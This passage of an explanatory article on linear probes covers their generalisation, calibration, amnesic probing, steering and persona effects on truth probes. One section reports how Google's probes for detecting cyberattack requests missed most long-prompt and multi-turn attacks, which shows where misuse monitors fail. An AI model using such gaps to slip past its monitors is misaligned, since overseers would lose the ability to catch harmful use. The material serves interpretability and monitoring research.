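Real text commonly differs from training text in length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Almost all the training prompts were short. The long test prompts contained a request and whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team set each threshold on short prompts and kept it for the other tests.

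| Probe | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Attacks missed, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
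| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |

As in the bridge example, averaging dilutes the signal, so the mean probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt. These error rates are for a single threshold, so the probe may still rank attacks above harmless prompts to some degree. A user would need a separate threshold for each prompt length to make use of that ranking.

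Taking the highest moving average of the token scores finds the attacks, but it raises false alarms on 13.6% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. The ten-token window does much better on both and needs no long training texts. Training on long prompts works about as well but costs 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The three attention probes in the table first pass each activation through a small network.

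Even the two best attention designs missed more than a quarter of the conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges over several turns, perhaps because the training data had only 41 such attacks. When the team sent uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than with either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

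### Remedies at the training stage

The most direct remedy is to train on the kinds of text the probe will be used on. When Mishra and colleagues divided the same 400 training questions equally among the four registers, AUROC on the three non-textbook registers rose by 0.061 on average, and by more than 0.12 on clinical notes for two of the models. AUROC on textbook text fell by at most 0.033. However, variety may matter less than choosing a good register. With the best layer for each test, a probe trained only on the patient register averaged an AUROC of 0.728 across all four registers, compared with 0.729 for a probe trained on all four.

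Variety across tasks has also helped. Poulis and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), whose truth probes failed on other tasks when trained on only one, but generalised better when trained on more than 40 datasets. However, in the discussion of *How well do truth probes generalise?*, Marks reports that adding negated statements to the training data for a probe on a 13-billion-parameter model helped with other negated statements but usually made the probe slightly worse on statements without negation.

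Another approach removes misleading cues from the labels. Bhandari and colleagues compared their balanced "True" or "False" labels with ordinary labels for correct and incorrect answers. They used small neural networks trained only on the TriviaQA question set. The ordinary labels gave higher scores on TriviaQA for two of three models, but the balanced labels did better in five of six tests on other question sets, by 0.05 on average over all six. The balanced probes also used activations from a different token, the appended word, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

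In their tests on Gemma 2 2B, compressing each activation from 2,304 numbers to 64 preserved 85% of the probe's above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. Testing only on TriviaQA would therefore underestimate how much compression can hurt the probe.

The fitting method can also help. In the medical study, difference-in-means and logistic regression had nearly the same average AUROC over all registers (0.724 and 0.721), but difference-in-means scored 0.07 higher on clinical notes. The L2 penalty on logistic regression was probably too weak, so the probe put large weights on low-variance directions that separated only the textbook examples, as in the worked example where LDA lost more than difference-in-means. Mishra and colleagues instead blame the penalty for tying logistic regression too closely to textbook text, which seems backwards, since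 a stronger penalty moves logistic regression towards difference-in-means.

### Keeping the threshold honest

A probe can still rank examples well on new text but need a new threshold. For Llama 3 8B, the threshold that best separated right from wrong medical answers was 0.64 on textbook text, 0.97 on the patient register, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on the colloquial register. Using the textbook threshold on the other registers would make the probe much less accurate than its AUROC suggests.

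The scores were also badly calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.341 across all models and registers. Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a fitted logistic curve, reduced the error to 0.135. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small calibration set. Only one of the 16 combinations of model and register had an error below 0.05, the usual standard for good calibration.

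For some models, a direct question is a reasonable alternative to a probe. When Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B were asked whether an answer was correct, the probability they gave to "Yes" had an AUROC within 0.01 of the probe's. Its AUROC also fell less when the register changed, by 0.063 compared with 0.095 for the probe.

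## Does the model use the direction a probe finds?

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information about a concept and that a weighted sum can pick it up. It doesn't show that this information affects the model's output. Even if it does, the model may use a different direction than the probe does. Suppose a model represents "this text mentions a bridge" along two directions at right angles, and its later layers respond to only one of them. A probe fitted to the other direction could have a high AUROC, and the model's output would depend on whether the text mentions a bridge, but changing the activations along the probe's direction would not change the output.

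A probe's scores on held-out texts support the claim that it can read the information. They don't show that the information affects the output, or that it does so through the probe's direction. To test those two claims, researchers change the activations while the model runs and measure how the output changes.

### Removing a direction and adding it

To remove a direction $w$, a researcher subtracts from each activation the part that lies along it:

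$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The three-number bridge probe from the start had the weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, and the bridge sentence had the activation $h = (1.5, 0.5, 2)$. Since $w \cdot h = 3.5$ and $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 5.25$, the researcher subtracts two-thirds of $w$ from $h$, which leaves about $(0.17, 1.17, 1.67)$. The dot product of this vector with $w$ is zero. Removing the $w$ component from the soup sentence's activation also makes its dot product with $w$ zero, so the probe gives both sentences the same score. The model then continues from the altered activations.

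If removing the direction barely changes the output, the model may not use the concept, or it may have another copy of the information. That copy can lie along another direction or at other tokens, where attention in a later layer can read it. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so a lack of effect from removing one direction is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

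If the output changes a lot, the removal may have damaged something else. Any other property whose direction is not at right angles to $w$ loses part of its signal too. The removal may also produce activations unlike any the model normally computes, for instance if $w \cdot h$ is large on all ordinary text and the researcher sets it to zero.

The opposite test, steering, adds the direction and measures whether the model's output moves towards the concept:

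$$h' = h + a\,\lVert h \rVert\, \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $a$ sets the strength. A weak push may do nothing and a strong one may garble the text, so a failure can simply mean that the strength was wrong. A success shows that the model responds to the direction, but not that it relies on that direction when nobody interferes. Even a random push can tip an answer that was nearly tied.

The result also depends on which output the researcher measures. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same directions at the same strength both when four models answered questionnaires about risk and when the models performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed the models' self-reports were largely different from the ones that changed their behavior.

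A vector that steers well may not match anything the model represents. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. However, many of the concepts come from *AxBench*, whose SAE labels often describe their features badly, so bad labels may explain some of the failures.

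### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned removal into a general test of whether a model uses a property. They removed each of six grammatical and naming properties from the BERT activations that go into the final word-prediction step. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), fits a linear classifier for the property and projects out the directions it uses. It repeats these steps on what remains until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

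As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows how often BERT still predicted the right word. Accuracy started at 94% because in this test the word was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
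| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't seem to need. The probes found them 83 to 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing this information didn't lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this test could not detect. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by only 0.8 and 1.5 points.

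Across the six properties tested, there was no correlation between how well a probe detected a property and how much removing that property hurt the model's performance, but six properties are too few to rule one out.

The row for grammatical relations is weak evidence about grammar, because BERT's activations have only 768 numbers and removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything, whichever directions they are. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered to 93% for the 45 part-of-speech tags but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing the 738 directions had evidently taken out much more than the relations.

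Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for the three properties in the top rows. In their run, random removal did more damage than INLP for the 45 tags and for grammatical relations, so the result gives no evidence that BERT uses either property. They then tried two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one difference-in-means direction per class, which runs from the average of all other classes to the average of that class. LEACE provably removes all the information about a property that a linear classifier could use.

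| Removing the 45 part-of-speech tags | Directions | Word accuracy | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

So BERT's predictions do depend on part of speech, but removing it causes a loss of 23 to 29 points, rather than the 82 in the original experiment. The two newer methods also give different estimates of some effects. Removing grammatical relations caused a loss of 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, although a new probe did about equally badly after either. A removal test can therefore give good evidence that a model uses a property without making clear how much the model depends on it.

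### Good at detecting, bad at steering

In *AxBench*'s steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards a concept. Another language model then gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
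|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The logistic probe and difference-in-means detect concepts almost equally well, but difference-in-means steers the model more than twice as well. It still steers poorly compared with a prompt that tells the model to include the concept.

How well a method steers also depends on how the researcher chooses the direction and the strength. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited the benchmark's poor steering results for SAEs. They used tagged posts from Stack Exchange forums to match features to concepts, kept only features that looked likely to affect the output, and tuned the strength for each one. The selected features steered nearly as well as the benchmark's LoRA baseline, which trains a small set of extra weights, but not as well as prompting. The comparison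 favours SAEs somewhat, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best feature-concept matches, while the original methods had to steer towards the concepts in the benchmark.

### Why the best separator is the wrong way to push

Some of a probe's weights pick up the concept and others cancel noise, but only those that pick up the concept are useful for steering. In the earlier example with two correlated numbers, only the first differed between the classes on average, but LDA gave the direction $(1, -0.8)$ to cancel their shared noise. Adding this direction, scaled to length one, raises the first number by 0.78 and lowers the second by 0.62, although the second number has nothing to do with the concept. Adding the difference-in-means direction changes only the first number. In an activation with thousands of numbers, the weights that cancel noise can make up most of the vector.

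A short calculation shows that this holds in general. Let $\Sigma_h$ be the covariance of the activations over all texts, positive and negative together. The covariance between each number in the activation and the LDA probe's score is then

$$\Sigma_h\, w_{\text{LDA}} \;\propto\; \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

So a text with a higher LDA score tends to differ from other texts along the difference in means, not along the probe's weights. In the example, the second number has a weight of −0.8 but is uncorrelated with the score.

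*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better on datasets whose positive and negative activations are further apart, and that it is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. A high AUROC is therefore a reasonable sign that steering towards a concept might work, even if the probe's weights are not the best steering vector.

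### Between the detector and the lever

Li, Patel and colleagues, and later Marks and Tegmark, found that difference-in-means can steer better than a trained probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, from November 2026, also tests directions between these two. It uses LDA with shrinkage, which becomes difference-in-means at $\alpha = 1$, and tries 13 values of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.999 as well as difference-in-means.

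The researchers tested truthfulness with questions and answers from TruthfulQA, measuring how much steering increased the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. They tested sentiment with Yelp reviews, measuring how much the steered model favoured positive words after "Overall, the experience was". Steering harder along any direction has more effect, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount.

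| Concept and model | Best $\alpha$ for detection | Best $\alpha$ for steering | Steering effect at $\alpha = 0.5$, relative to difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50–0.76 | 0.997 | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.50 | 0.990–0.997 | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma 3 12B | 0.24–0.50 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Sentiment, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Sentiment, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
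| Sentiment, Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 0.91–0.97 | 1.00 |

In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference-in-means direction than the best direction for detection was. The best detectors had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for difference-in-means. The main tests used one layer per model, at about 44% depth. In a sweep over ten depths, the best steering direction was again the closer of the two in 59 of 60 cases.

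The noise-cancelling weights explain most of the pattern. The researchers predicted each direction's steering effect by assuming that only the part of the push along the difference in means matters. Across the 14 directions, these predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. Directions near the LDA end had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with difference-in-means, and the researchers could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along them before reaching the limit on side effects.

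The best detector came close to the best direction for steering in two situations. One was sentiment, where the best detector steered about as well as difference-in-means, but this depended on the texts. The probe had used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When both used the steering prompt, the direction at $\alpha = 0.5$ had only 22 to 54% of the effect of difference-in-means. That range overstates the gap between the best detector and difference-in-means, because the best detector had also moved closer to difference-in-means, reaching $\alpha = 0.97$ in Llama.

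The other situation was a concept the researchers call "unknown", meaning that none of a model's six answers to a trivia question was correct. They steered the models towards it and counted how many wrong answers turned into "I don't know". On questions where a model had kept changing its wrong answer, the share rose as follows:

| Direction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 44 points | 30 points | 18 points |
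| Best detector | 32 points | 28 points | 18 points |
| Random direction | 7 points | 9 points | 1 point |

Steering with the detector worked almost as well as steering with difference-in-means in Qwen and Gemma. The random direction shows how much of an apparent steering effect can come from disturbing a model that was already unsure. On wrong answers that a model had given consistently, difference-in-means added only 2 to 5 points. The labels may also have helped, because the models had declined to answer most of the "unknown" questions. The direction may therefore represent declining to answer more than not knowing.

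### A scholar from the year 1500

A probe's scores may closely follow a model's answers even if the probe hasn't found what produces them. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) told Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then said that 41 to 89% of the false beliefs of that time were true, compared with 3 to 6% without the persona. Truth probes' scores for these falsehoods also moved closer to "true".

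Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the model's answers by only 0 to 13%. For example, if a persona raised the share of endorsed falsehoods from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would still leave the share at about 57%. If the persona changed the answers by changing what the model represents as true, removing these directions should have reversed most of the effect.

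Ghosh also fitted a truth probe at the position where the model generates its answer. The probe's scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when Ghosh used LoRA.

Ghosh is fairly confident that the persona affects the answers, and concludes with less certainty that it does so through some other feature at that position. The experiment shows that most of the effect can remain without the directions the probes found. Truth may still play a part, because the models may also represent it in directions these probes missed, or in a nonlinear form.

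The result matters for lie detection because a truth probe may give a high score to a false statement that fits the persona a model has adopted. To detect such statements, the probe would have to track what is true regardless of the persona.

### Does the model respond in straight lines?

Steering usually rests on two assumptions about directions. One is that a stronger push gives more of the same concept, and the other is that adding two directions gives both concepts. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues against relying on either. Hewitt, who had earlier devised control tasks for probes with Liang, trained steering vectors by gradient descent and found counterexamples to both:

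- One vector steered a model towards four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was to write responses with negative sentiment.
- Two vectors each steered towards a task of their own, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

The MLPs make such behaviour possible because their neurons respond nonlinearly. Suppose the outputs of three neurons stay at zero until the strength $a$ of a push passes 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and then rise in proportion to the excess. If the next layer adds the first and third outputs and subtracts twice the second, the result is positive only when $a$ is between 1 and 3. Other neurons can respond to other ranges, so pushing along a single direction can have several unrelated effects.

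One objection is that Hewitt went looking for these vectors, and that a difference in means or an SAE feature might behave more regularly because it comes from activations the model really produces. Hewitt sees no reason to call such vectors more natural, points out that trained vectors steer better, and challenges critics to define naturalness in a way that excludes the counterexamples. That is a fair demand of anyone who says that every direction has a fixed meaning. But the experiments show only that irregular directions exist, not how often an ordinary difference-in-means direction is irregular, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

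We have good reasons to expect the model to be fairly linear. Each attention block and MLP begins by multiplying its normalised input by a matrix, so later layers can easily use information that lies along a direction. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, predicted and measured steering effects match closely, which also suggests a roughly linear response. But those pushes were very small, and almost any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. Changing the task of a whole response presumably takes a larger push, so the two results are compatible. Researchers who draw conclusions from steering should therefore try several strengths and test combinations of directions separately.

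This argument mostly doesn't apply to detection. Hewitt agrees that linear probes work well and that models often represent high-level concepts in ways that are easy to read. A probe scores activations that the model computed by itself, so its AUROC on new texts doesn't depend on what would happen if someone added the probe's weights to those activations.
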